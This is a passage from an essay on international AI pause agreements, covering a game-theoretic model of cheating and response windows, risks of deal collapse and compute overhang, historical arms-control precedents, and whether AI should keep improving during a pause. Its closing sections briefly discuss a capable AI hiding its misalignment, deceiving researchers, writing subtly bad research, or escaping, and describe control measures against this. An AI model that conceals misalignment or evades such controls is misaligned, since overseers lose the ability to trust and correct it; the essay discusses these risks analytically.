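
### A model of the shrinking response window

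In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how growing compute affects the temptation to cheat. He imagines two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower improves partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, and at first copying supplies about 81 per cent of its progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

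If both countries pause but compute keeps doubling every six months, each will have 16 times as much after two years. Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so the follower's research could go four times as fast. If the follower started cheating then, it would catch the halted leader in 5.74 months. Neither country's AI has improved during the pause, so anyone comparing their best models would see no change. But the response window, the time a country has to act between the start of another's secret advance and the point when that advance becomes decisive, has fallen by more than half.

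In a simplified version of the model, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ,

where G is the gap between the countries, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that it closes by copying each month. Suppose δ is about 0.13 and copying starts out 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research, so that δG/a is 3.9. T is then 12 months. If a becomes four times as large, T falls to about five months. The full model uses slightly different numbers.

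A country gains by cheating only if it is likely enough to get away with it. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other responds too late. If the other country catches the cheater in time, it restarts its own programme and both race. A cheater with a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time can therefore expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping the pause.

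If inspectors detect a secret advance at an average rate of m per month, their chance of detecting it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Write C for the payoff from keeping the pause, R for racing and B for successful cheating. To deter cheating, inspectors need

m ≥ ln[(B − R)/(C − R)] / w = 0.383 / w.

Monitoring also costs money. If each unit of m costs η, a country will pay only as long as the total is less than it gains by avoiding a race:

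m ≤ (C − R) / η = 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056.

Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's window drops below that at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would burden each country more than the pause would benefit it. The table shows how far this date moves when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the deal is worth keeping |
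|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the model stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The deal never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's secret advance also gets faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
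| The follower has as much compute as the leader | The deal never starts |

The pause in the example lasts 36 months. By month 31.8, a cheater would need as long to catch up as the pause has left to run, so the planned restart would come first, and the deal does not fail at that point. Shared safety research helps because it makes it safer to keep the pause, which gives both countries more to lose by cheating.

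### What the model does and doesn't settle

The shrinking window follows from fairly simple assumptions about compute, but the dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgement and fitted the rate of copying to them. The cost of monitoring is invented too, and Gan writes that there is no evidence on how much governments value survival and control of AI.

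The dates depend heavily on the assumed risk. The example assumes that governments see a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race. The physical part of Gan's model uses 80 per cent, and a leader who believed that would rather keep waiting than respond to a cheater by racing. The threat to race would not be credible until six months of safety research had made a race less deadly, and the deal would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a 28 per cent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the deal collapses almost at once.

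Gan also assumes that a country loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes it. Yet in the same model, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI better than top human experts, because the follower's research is slow. If all that mattered were building such AI first, the follower would gain little by cheating. The assumption makes more sense if a country could use a temporary lead immediately, for example to break into its rival's military networks.

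Deterrence is a low standard, because at the minimum level of monitoring a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. That level may deter a government that calculates as Gan's does, but not one that is desperate or badly misjudges its chances.

The model is more useful for writing the terms of a deal than for predicting when one will end. Suppose a treaty requires inspectors to find any secret programme within a year. That would be soon enough at the start of Gan's pause. But a follower that began cheating in month 12 would catch up in 8.61 months. Inspectors who found the programme after ten months would meet the treaty's standard but be too late, so the standard would have to tighten every year.

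Plan A's pause at the level of top experts is supposed to last five years, from 2035 to 2040. Extending Gan's equations to month 60 gives a window of about one month. Inspectors would then need to detect cheating about 11 times as fast as at the start, and the deal would be worth keeping only if monitoring cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes.

However, Plan A adds chips much more slowly by then. According to Forethought, compute under Plan A grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040, compared with a factor of four in Gan's example. In the middle of that range, with Gan's other assumptions unchanged, the window would take about four or five years to reach its critical length. A five-year pause therefore looks possible, but only if governments limit the supply of chips.

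Plan A also narrows the gap between its members, which makes cheating faster. Even at the start of the pause, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up. If the countries also had equally good AI, neither would need to catch up, and how long a deal could hold would depend on how large a head start is decisive. Gan's deal would last until month 12.4 if a decisive head start takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but it would never start if six months is enough. Letting China catch up may be necessary to get China to sign, but it leaves both countries less time to respond to cheating.

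### The chance that a deal breaks down

The countries Gan describes leave the agreement only in secret. A real government could also withdraw openly after an election, or stay in and stop cooperating with inspectors. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project puts the chance that a deal dissolves or is badly weakened within five years at roughly 35 to 40 per cent, with wide error bars. He thinks each outcome accounts for about half of that chance. A colleague says the group has run several wargames of this kind of agreement and that it often breaks down, although governments could make it harder to leave.

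The wargames are good evidence that agreements can easily break down, but weaker evidence of how often they would. Players usually get through years of diplomacy in a few hours and don't have to face voters afterwards. They can still discover ways to fail that nobody had planned for.

If the risk stayed constant at Lifland's rate, 60 to 65 per cent of the remaining deals would survive each five-year period. After ten years 36 to 42 per cent would be intact, and after 30 years about 5 to 8 per cent. On these figures, a 25-year shutdown would have about a one in ten chance of lasting its full term.

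The risk may not stay constant, though. Friedman reports that the group's own analysis gives a 48 per cent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, whereas a constant risk would give 58 to 64 per cent. If both estimates are right, a deal that survives its first five years has only a 13 to 20 per cent chance of failing in the next five. If that lower rate continued, 21 to 29 per cent of deals would be intact after 30 years. The two estimates may reflect different people's judgement, so these figures are only suggestive.

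One reason the risk may fall over time is that weak deals fail early. In an invented example, if half of all deals have a 2 per cent chance of failing each year and half have a 20 per cent chance, the average risk in the first year is 11 per cent. After ten years most of the riskier deals have failed, and the average risk among the survivors is about 4 per cent, although no individual deal has become safer. The risk may also fall as inspectors gain experience and companies build their businesses around the rules. Lifland adds that better AI could help stabilise a deal, which is partly why he guesses that a full shutdown would break down sooner than Plan A. He isn't confident, since better AI could also be destabilising.

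The risk could also rise over time. The leaders who signed the deal leave office, and voters forget what frightened them, particularly if the deal works and nothing terrible happens. Cheating gets faster as chips accumulate. The risk might fall for a few years while the arrangements settle, then rise as the time to respond to cheating shrinks. Earlier treaties offer some check on these guesses.

Open collapse looks like a bigger danger than a secret project, and better inspection does little to prevent it when a president no longer wants the deal. One member of the group behind Plan A estimated around a 10 per cent chance that a covert project reaches top-expert-level AI undetected before 2040, and about a 50 per cent chance that the deal dissolves or is significantly degraded by then.

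Domestic law might help more. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he may regret that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks a deal would be more likely if the United States had already begun to regulate its own companies well. Such laws could also outlast the treaty, because if a president withdrew, companies would still have to obey any limits Congress had passed, at least until Congress repealed them.

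### Chips that accumulate during the wait

If Plan A collapsed, companies would race with all the chips they had added under it. In his Forethought article, Davidson calculates how much faster that race would go. The world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

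Banned methods would accumulate too, and a cheater could adopt years' worth of them almost at once. More and more companies and countries would have enough chips, and each would have a reason to break the agreement first if it suspected that another was about to.

The most extreme of these figures are doubtful. In a discussion of the Forethought article, one commenter points out that some research takes time however many chips are available, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. If a tenth of a year's work consists of such waiting and only the rest gets faster, a speed-up of 25 times would reduce the year to about 50 days, and one of 600 times would reduce it to 37. Davidson's basic point still holds, because 37 days is far too short for governments to react carefully, but the additional danger between 2033 and 2040 would be much smaller than his figures imply.

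The extra speed should worry people who think a race would be moderately dangerous more than those who think it would almost certainly be fatal. Davidson observes that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, the added chips could create a danger that did not exist before.

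The AI Futures Project knew about this problem when it wrote Plan A, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls Davidson's criticism constructive. The project's main answer is the mutual threat to destroy new data centres. If that worked, both countries would lose the added chips but keep whatever they had learned about alignment by then. Lifland considers that knowledge a large part of what Plan A would gain even if it failed after three years.

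This answer gets weaker as more countries catch up. Davidson asks where Europe would put its data centres if it reached the frontier. Some would presumably be within reach of the United States and some within reach of China, so the United States could no longer stop a European project without Chinese help. China and Europe could also cheat together, and the United States could not stop them. Adding a third member therefore means that each has to rely partly on a rival, rather than only on its own ability to respond.

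A moratorium need not lead to a faster race if it collapses. Critics of the argument that a pause leaves a dangerous surplus of chips point out that progress in AI drives investment in chips and power plants. If companies could not train better models, they would probably buy fewer chips. Gan's model also omits this effect, because its compute grows at the same rate whatever the countries agree. Plan A deliberately adds chips to make AI more capable without relying on unfamiliar methods, so a faster race after a collapse would result from that choice, not from waiting itself.

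### A new method that needs few chips

Controls on compute work only while dangerous AI needs a lot of compute. One critic of Plan A thinks researchers who can communicate freely will probably find a learning method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. The alignment researcher Steve Byrnes has similarly argued that progress towards general AI depends mostly on people who experiment with toy models and publish what they find. Once they have the right approach, he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch, which would be too many for any inspector to monitor.

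Supporters of Plan A reply that sudden advances that need far less compute than the leading companies use have been rare. Researchers have long been able to think about brain-like designs and have not made one work, which suggests that it is very hard. One supporter would worry more if Plan A greatly increased the effort going into the search for such designs.

But Plan A might do that, because by 2035 there would be billions of copies of top-expert-level AI, and even a small fraction of them could put more work into the problem than all human researchers have so far. Monitoring is supposed to keep these AIs from doing forbidden research, but another critic doubts that any amount of regulation could hold back millions of systems that intelligent for long. Slow progress in the past is therefore reassuring about the first few years of a deal, but much less so about the late 2030s.

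The human brain shows that general intelligence can run on very little power, so a far more efficient method than today's is probably possible. Nobody knows how close anyone is to finding it, but even a small yearly chance of a breakthrough adds up over a long agreement. If the yearly chance were 2 per cent (an invented figure), the total would be about 10 per cent over five years and 45 per cent over 30. If a ban on research cut the yearly chance to 0.2 per cent, the 30-year figure would fall to about 6 per cent. A short pause may not need such a ban, but one lasting decades almost certainly would.

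The danger from a new method also depends on how many chips are already available to run it. Another commenter on Forethought's article doubts that today's language models will cause an intelligence explosion, because they learn new skills too slowly. He worries more that spending on these models is building up an enormous stock of chips, which could be used to run a better method as soon as someone found one. On this view, even people who expect current AI to stall have reason to limit chips.

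Davidson suggests making new methods less useful to anyone outside the agreement. Developers could favour methods that work only on a very large scale, and could design their software and chips so closely together that stolen software would run very inefficiently on ordinary hardware. This would slow down a thief or a small covert project, but not an independent researcher who found a method that needed little computing power and ran well on chips anyone can buy.

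## What earlier restraints on technology show

Most estimates of how long an AI agreement would last are expert guesses, but history offers a rough check on them. Over the past century, governments and scientists have tried to limit battleships, nuclear weapons, germ warfare, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and several kinds of genetic experiment. One of these restraints ended within two years, while others are still in force after fifty.

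### A plan to give up the bomb

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and parts of its government seriously considered giving them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the attempt failed. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished a plan in March. The committee assumed that inspectors alone could not stop countries from making bombs, so it proposed a new UN authority that would own all the raw material for bombs and run every plant that could serve a weapons programme. The authority would spread the plants among several countries so that none would have a great advantage if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in the last stage.

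Under the plan, countries could still have run nuclear power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. Denaturing can't do this, though experts at the time believed it could. If governments had adopted the plan, they might have shipped bomb material around the world, thinking it was harmless fuel. An AI agreement could go wrong in the same way, because Plan A relies on chip-checking equipment that nobody has finished building.

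Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to represent the United States, changed the plan before presenting it in June. He added swift punishment for violators and said no country could veto it. His version also began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then walk away before giving up anything important. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs destroyed first, within three months, and wanted each country to punish its own violators. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

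Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin was determined to have a bomb and opposed foreign inspections. Many American officials saw no hurry, because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. Any order of steps in the plan also favoured one side, because only the United States had the bomb.

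A fair bargain might have been easier to find if the two countries had been equally strong. Negotiators of an AI agreement have an advantage here, because China already has the technology and is only months behind the United States. But the small gap also leaves less time to respond to cheating.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into the outcome of a single case. Encouragingly, a radical idea became official policy only seven months after Hiroshima, in the Acheson–Lilienthal report. But a world war and the destruction of two cities had helped persuade people, and a comparable warning about AI may not come in time.

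### Nuclear agreements that lasted

The UN dissolved its atomic commission in 1952, and a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, followed in 1957. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly on a dangerous technology. Later treaties mostly support this.

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to make them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate on disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built bombs. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons programme, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. States have started or considered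 more than thirty weapons programmes, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) now find it hard to agree on anything new. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran, much as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had over other regional disputes. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 conference*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The treaty survives these failures because its ban and inspections continue whether or not a conference agrees on a final text.

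In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, because they could not agree on inspections. All three kept to the ban but went on testing underground. France and China refused to sign and tested in the air for years. A 1996 treaty against all tests has never come into force. Most countries have followed it anyway, but India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

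These agreements lasted partly because they required little of the strongest countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty kept the number of nuclear powers small while the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads. A similar AI treaty would keep smaller countries from building superintelligence but let the two leading countries continue. That would help little if those two countries' systems are the main danger. The treaty's durability is therefore rather weak evidence that a moratorium or Plan A would last.

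### When inspections reveal too much

Rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so could save them a great deal of money. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

In their model, a country compares what it could gain by arming secretly with what it would lose by ending the deal. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, a deal can hold only if

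[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k,

where λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer the country for complying, G is what a newly armed country gains compared with being punished, and k is the cost of arming. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the rival needs at least a 44 per cent chance of detection. If spies and satellites give it only 20 per cent, the country has to admit inspectors. But the deal will still fail if the inspectors learn so much that the rival would rather attack than keep it.

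Iraq faced this problem after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors had to confirm that it had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, while the United States was secretly helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA got its own people into the inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam personally, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security. Saddam obstructed them, and American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

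Some arms limits can be checked without inspectors. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships until the mid-1930s, and governments could check compliance through spies and newspapers because a battleship takes years to build in an open shipyard. The same powers failed to limit aircraft. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so limits would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had.

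Negotiators sometimes find ways to check compliance without exposing other secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors monitored one missile factory with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of others. AI inspectors would need something similar to check what a data centre is doing without copying a company's code. But good verification cannot save a treaty that governments no longer want. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* lists the 1987 treaty among several that countries have abandoned, and notes that Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of another, New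 START, in 2023.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out any loss of military secrets, so real governments may accept less inspection than his model suggests.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and the economy use them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections would make a Soviet attack less likely by showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

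A technology can also become easier or harder to control. Talks on freezing long-range missiles failed in 1964, when missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, and the superpowers agreed to limit them. Vaynman and Volpe credit the silos, which visibly set missiles apart from space rockets, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Space weapons became harder to control. Once a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one, three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed.

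Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control is hardest when a technology is used almost everywhere and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They call this combination a "dead zone". Of the five technologies they found there, only biotechnology had a treaty limiting weapons, and that treaty was badly flawed. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too.

### Germ weapons and the ozone layer

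The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing or stockpiling germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect defence and business secrets.

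The Biological Weapons Convention survived 17 years of Soviet cheating because germ weapons did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage over a rival with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement might not survive cheating for that long, because a hidden project could reach an intelligence explosion within 17 years.

Even a government that knows about cheating may not act. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. A more hopeful analysis in War on the Rocks finds that rivals can reach agreements even in tense times and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Past violations may well have done less harm than sceptics think, but governments usually had years to respond to them.

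The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer worked much better. Governments signed it in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. At first it only reduced the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans. Later amendments required rich countries to stop making nearly all of them by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010. Nearly every country took part. Members restricted trade with nonmembers, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change.

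Substitutes made it far easier to phase out CFCs. Chemical companies could sell the replacements, and their customers still got refrigerators that worked. When emissions of one banned chemical rose again after 2012, scientists detected the rise in the atmosphere, reported it in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The correction took years, but the ozone layer could recover from a delay of that length.

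### Pauses by scientists

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They had no legal power to enforce the request, but researchers largely complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume in laboratories with suitable safeguards. American health authorities issued detailed rules in June 1976, less than two years after the pause began.

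This pause was short because its organisers wanted a short one. They knew roughly what would let them restart, namely rules for containing dangerous organisms. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and hardly any companies yet stood to lose money. A pause on AI would have to restrain companies that already have customers, and nobody knows what the equivalent of a secure laboratory would be for a superintelligence.

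Scientists and governments have held back from cloning human babies for much longer. After researchers announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned the practice, and nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. There is little demand for cloned babies, many people find the idea repellent, and everyone can tell whether a baby is a clone.

Editing genes that children would inherit might prevent some diseases. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The restraint largely survived because his breach did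 not force anyone else to follow. The first serious breach of a ban on superintelligence could leave no chance to restore the ban.

### What lists of past restraints can tell us

Famous cases are a poor sample, and several researchers have looked for others. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas describes dozens of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt. For example, the physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas has said his full list includes about 160 candidates, many of which need much more study.

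Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint succeeds because they hear less about weapons that were never built than about those that exist. They may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. But some of his cases may not be examples of restraint. He attributes the decline of electric cars in the early 1900s partly to drivers who thought petrol cars were more masculine. One reader replied that batteries could not compete with petrol engines until recently.

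AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for three cases that the research group has studied in detail:

| Technology | Estimated value of what people gave up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
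| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards slowed the research |

These large figures suggest that people sometimes restrain a technology even when it would be very valuable. However, no single company would have collected most of the money from geoengineering, whereas AI companies already earn billions from their models. The three cases also show that restraint can be a mistake. If the vaccine estimate is right, hundreds of thousands of people may have died because of caution.

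None of these lists can show how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* found cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, then chose promising ones to study. The project looks for successes, and nobody has counted the tempting technologies that people went on to build. With 160 successes, the rate would be 16 per cent if there were 1,000 tempting technologies in all, built or not, and 1.6 per cent if there were 10,000.

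The definition of restraint also matters. Korzekwa (2023) says in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that the project includes people who merely hesitated or were cautious about a technology. Vaynman and Volpe avoid part of the problem by covering every type of weapon that meets their criteria, including failures. But they cover only weapons, so their results offer little evidence about civilian research or voluntary pauses by scientists.

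### How AI compares

The lists are more useful for finding out why a restraint lasted. Five features recur: how much people gain from the technology, how easily others can detect a breach, whether good substitutes exist, how many actors must cooperate, and whether it is clear what is forbidden. The table compares the first four.

| Restraint | What people gave up | Detecting a breach | Substitutes | Who had to cooperate | How long it held |
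|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Larger battleships | Easy | Other ships and aircraft | Five naval powers | 1922 to the mid-1930s |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear weapons, for most members | Possible with inspectors | Protection by an ally | Nearly all countries | Since 1970, with breaches |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Germ weapons | Very hard | Other weapons | Nearly all countries | Since 1975, with one huge breach |
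| Montreal Protocol | CFCs | Reliable but slow | Good | Nearly all countries, few large producers | Since 1989, with small breaches |
| DNA pause | Some experiments | Hard | Other experiments | A small research community | Under two years, by design |
| Frontier AI in late 2026 | Very large commercial and military gains | Easier for big data centres, hard for new methods | Existing models and narrow tools | Two main governments and a few leading companies, at first | No binding halt yet |

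AI's value is the biggest obstacle to restraining it. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but nobody can see a similar limit to the usefulness of more AI. Maas adds that projects were easier to abandon when they were long, uncertain and unprofitable until the end, especially if one institution controlled them. AI companies, however, can sell every improvement along the way. Maas also thought the public was less averse to AI than to some earlier technologies, but this may be changing, since polls show that strong majorities oppose building machines smarter than people.

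Analysts disagree most about detection. Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to fail because military and civilian systems will look alike. A cap on training compute avoids this difficulty by applying to both. Their study leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it doesn't directly test whether governments could control AI chips. They note that no arms treaty limits such components, but add that countries have had little reason to try. Their other worry, that inspections reveal too much, still applies to a compute cap, because inspectors in a data centre could learn about many commercial and military projects at once.

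Earlier restraints on technology suggest regulating how countries use AI instead of what they build. This might work for cyberattacks, since other countries could punish the attacker afterwards. It would not help much with a superintelligence that people could no longer control.

Substitutes for advanced AI would serve some users better than others. A hospital might be content with a narrow tool for reading scans, but a company that wants to automate its research, or an army that wants to plan faster than its enemy, will still want the more capable model. The Montreal Protocol is therefore an encouraging precedent for restricting ordinary products, but a much weaker one for stopping the race to build more advanced AI.

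The number of actors is more favourable at present. Gan observes that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, and a pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe are less optimistic, because private companies drive AI and entering the field is easier than building an atomic bomb was. Both views seem right, but for different periods. A few companies and chip makers matter most now, but more will matter as methods improve and chips spread.

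A limit on training compute, measured in FLOP, is about as clear as a limit on a battleship's tonnage. But a training run of fixed size can produce a better model every year, whereas the danger of a 35,000-ton ship stays roughly within what its guns and engines allow. Superintelligence is also much less clearly defined than a cloned baby, and companies would have good reason to dispute whether they had built it.

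An agreement that scores poorly today may become possible later. Vaynman argues in a book on arms control that a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to sign. If so, governments should have a draft ready in advance, since the opportunity may be brief.

### Leaps after a pause

Opponents of an AI pause often warn that progress would leap forward when the pause ended. Two earlier arms agreements ended somewhat like this. The naval treaties limited each battleship to 35,000 tons. Japan left the system at the end of 1936. A year later it began building the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons that it had started designing while the limits still applied. But Japan had already planned battleships of more than 47,000 tons before the 1922 treaty, so the treaties may not have made its later ships any larger.

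Nuclear testing is a faster example. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and carried out more than fifty tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, about 50 megatons. In 1962 both superpowers tested more than in any year before the pause. Their weapons designers had kept working through the pause of almost three years and had plenty of new designs to try.

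Genetic engineering also advanced quickly after the scientists' pause. Researchers used bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and patients could buy it in 1982. However, the pause covered only some experiments, and there is little sign that it caused the rapid progress that followed.

AI's own history may be the closest parallel to the worry about accumulating chips. Maas suggests that neural networks, the basis of today's models, may have lost decades because early funding and hardware favoured a different approach. Nobody had imposed a pause on them, but in the meantime the video game industry made graphics chips cheap and powerful. When researchers used two of these chips to train a neural network for an image-recognition contest in 2012, it beat its rivals by a wide margin, and the field changed within a few years.

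Four examples are too few to show how often leaps happen, and it isn't clear that the technology in any of them went further than it would have without the delay. But they suggest that a sudden restart is more likely when people keep preparing during the pause. Japan designed its battleship, the superpowers designed their bombs, and the games industry improved its chips. A pause on AI that did not restrict chip production or research into new methods would allow the same kind of preparation.

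## Whether AI should keep improving during the wait

Supporters of Plan A and Plan S agree that a pause achieves little if people learn nothing more about alignment during it, but they disagree about whether to build stronger AI to help with the research. Plan A lets AI improve under inspection until it matches top human experts. Plan S stops frontier progress, so researchers use only the models they already have.

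### The case for continuing

Lifland prefers Plan A mainly because he thinks any deal could easily fail within a few years. He therefore wants people to get as much done each year as they safely can, and stronger AI can do more.

Lifland asks what people would have gained if a deal dissolved after three years. Under Plan A, steadily better AI would have helped researchers learn much more about alignment, and governments might be using AI to make better decisions. Under Plan S, researchers would have done much less useful work in the same three years. Lifland thinks even that would be a big improvement on racing from the start.

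Stronger AI would also give researchers more realistic systems to study. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Maxwell Tabarrok, who opposes any slowdown in AI, asking what anyone could have learned during a pause in 2023 about making Anthropic's much later Mythos model safe. The question is fair, but if everyone had paused in 2023, the need to make Mythos safe would also have been delayed.

Kokotajlo said in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that human researchers working alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade. He thought a billion AIs might do it in a few years if they were as good as human researchers, thought 100 times as fast and were not being deceptive. In one year they would do 100 billion years' worth of human work, though some of it would be duplication and some experiments would still take months.

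In Lifland's example, the deal collapses after three years. Plan A takes about five years to reach top-expert-level AI, so the deal would end before the billion expert researchers existed. He estimates that more than a third of deals would fail or weaken badly before then. The AI available in year three would still be very useful, since the economy in the Plan A scenario grows by about 85 per cent a year around that time. But a shortened Plan A would yield far less than the full one.

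### The case for stopping

Critics of Plan A doubt that AI can do the hardest parts of alignment research safely. Someone has to judge whether a method that works on today's models will still work on a system smarter than its designers. An AI that can make that judgement may also be able to deceive the people who rely on it. Kokotajlo shares some of this worry, because a capable AI that understood its situation could hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to.

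Plan A includes precautions in case the AIs are dishonest. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, guards would search people for USB drives, and teams of people and AIs would pose as traitors and keep attacking the security. Researchers would also deliberately create some misaligned AIs, under very tight control, to find out what they could do. These precautions might keep an AI from escaping, but they would do less to prevent it from writing subtly bad research.

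Plan A also depends on officials making a long series of correct decisions. Each time they raised the limit on capabilities, they would have to tell a good safety case from a bad one, which one critic calls essentially an unsolved problem. Another critic doubts that dozens of companies would apply the best safety methods every time, for years. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials raise the limit 40 times. If each decision has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a catastrophic mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 4 per cent. At 0.5 per cent each, it is about 18 per cent.

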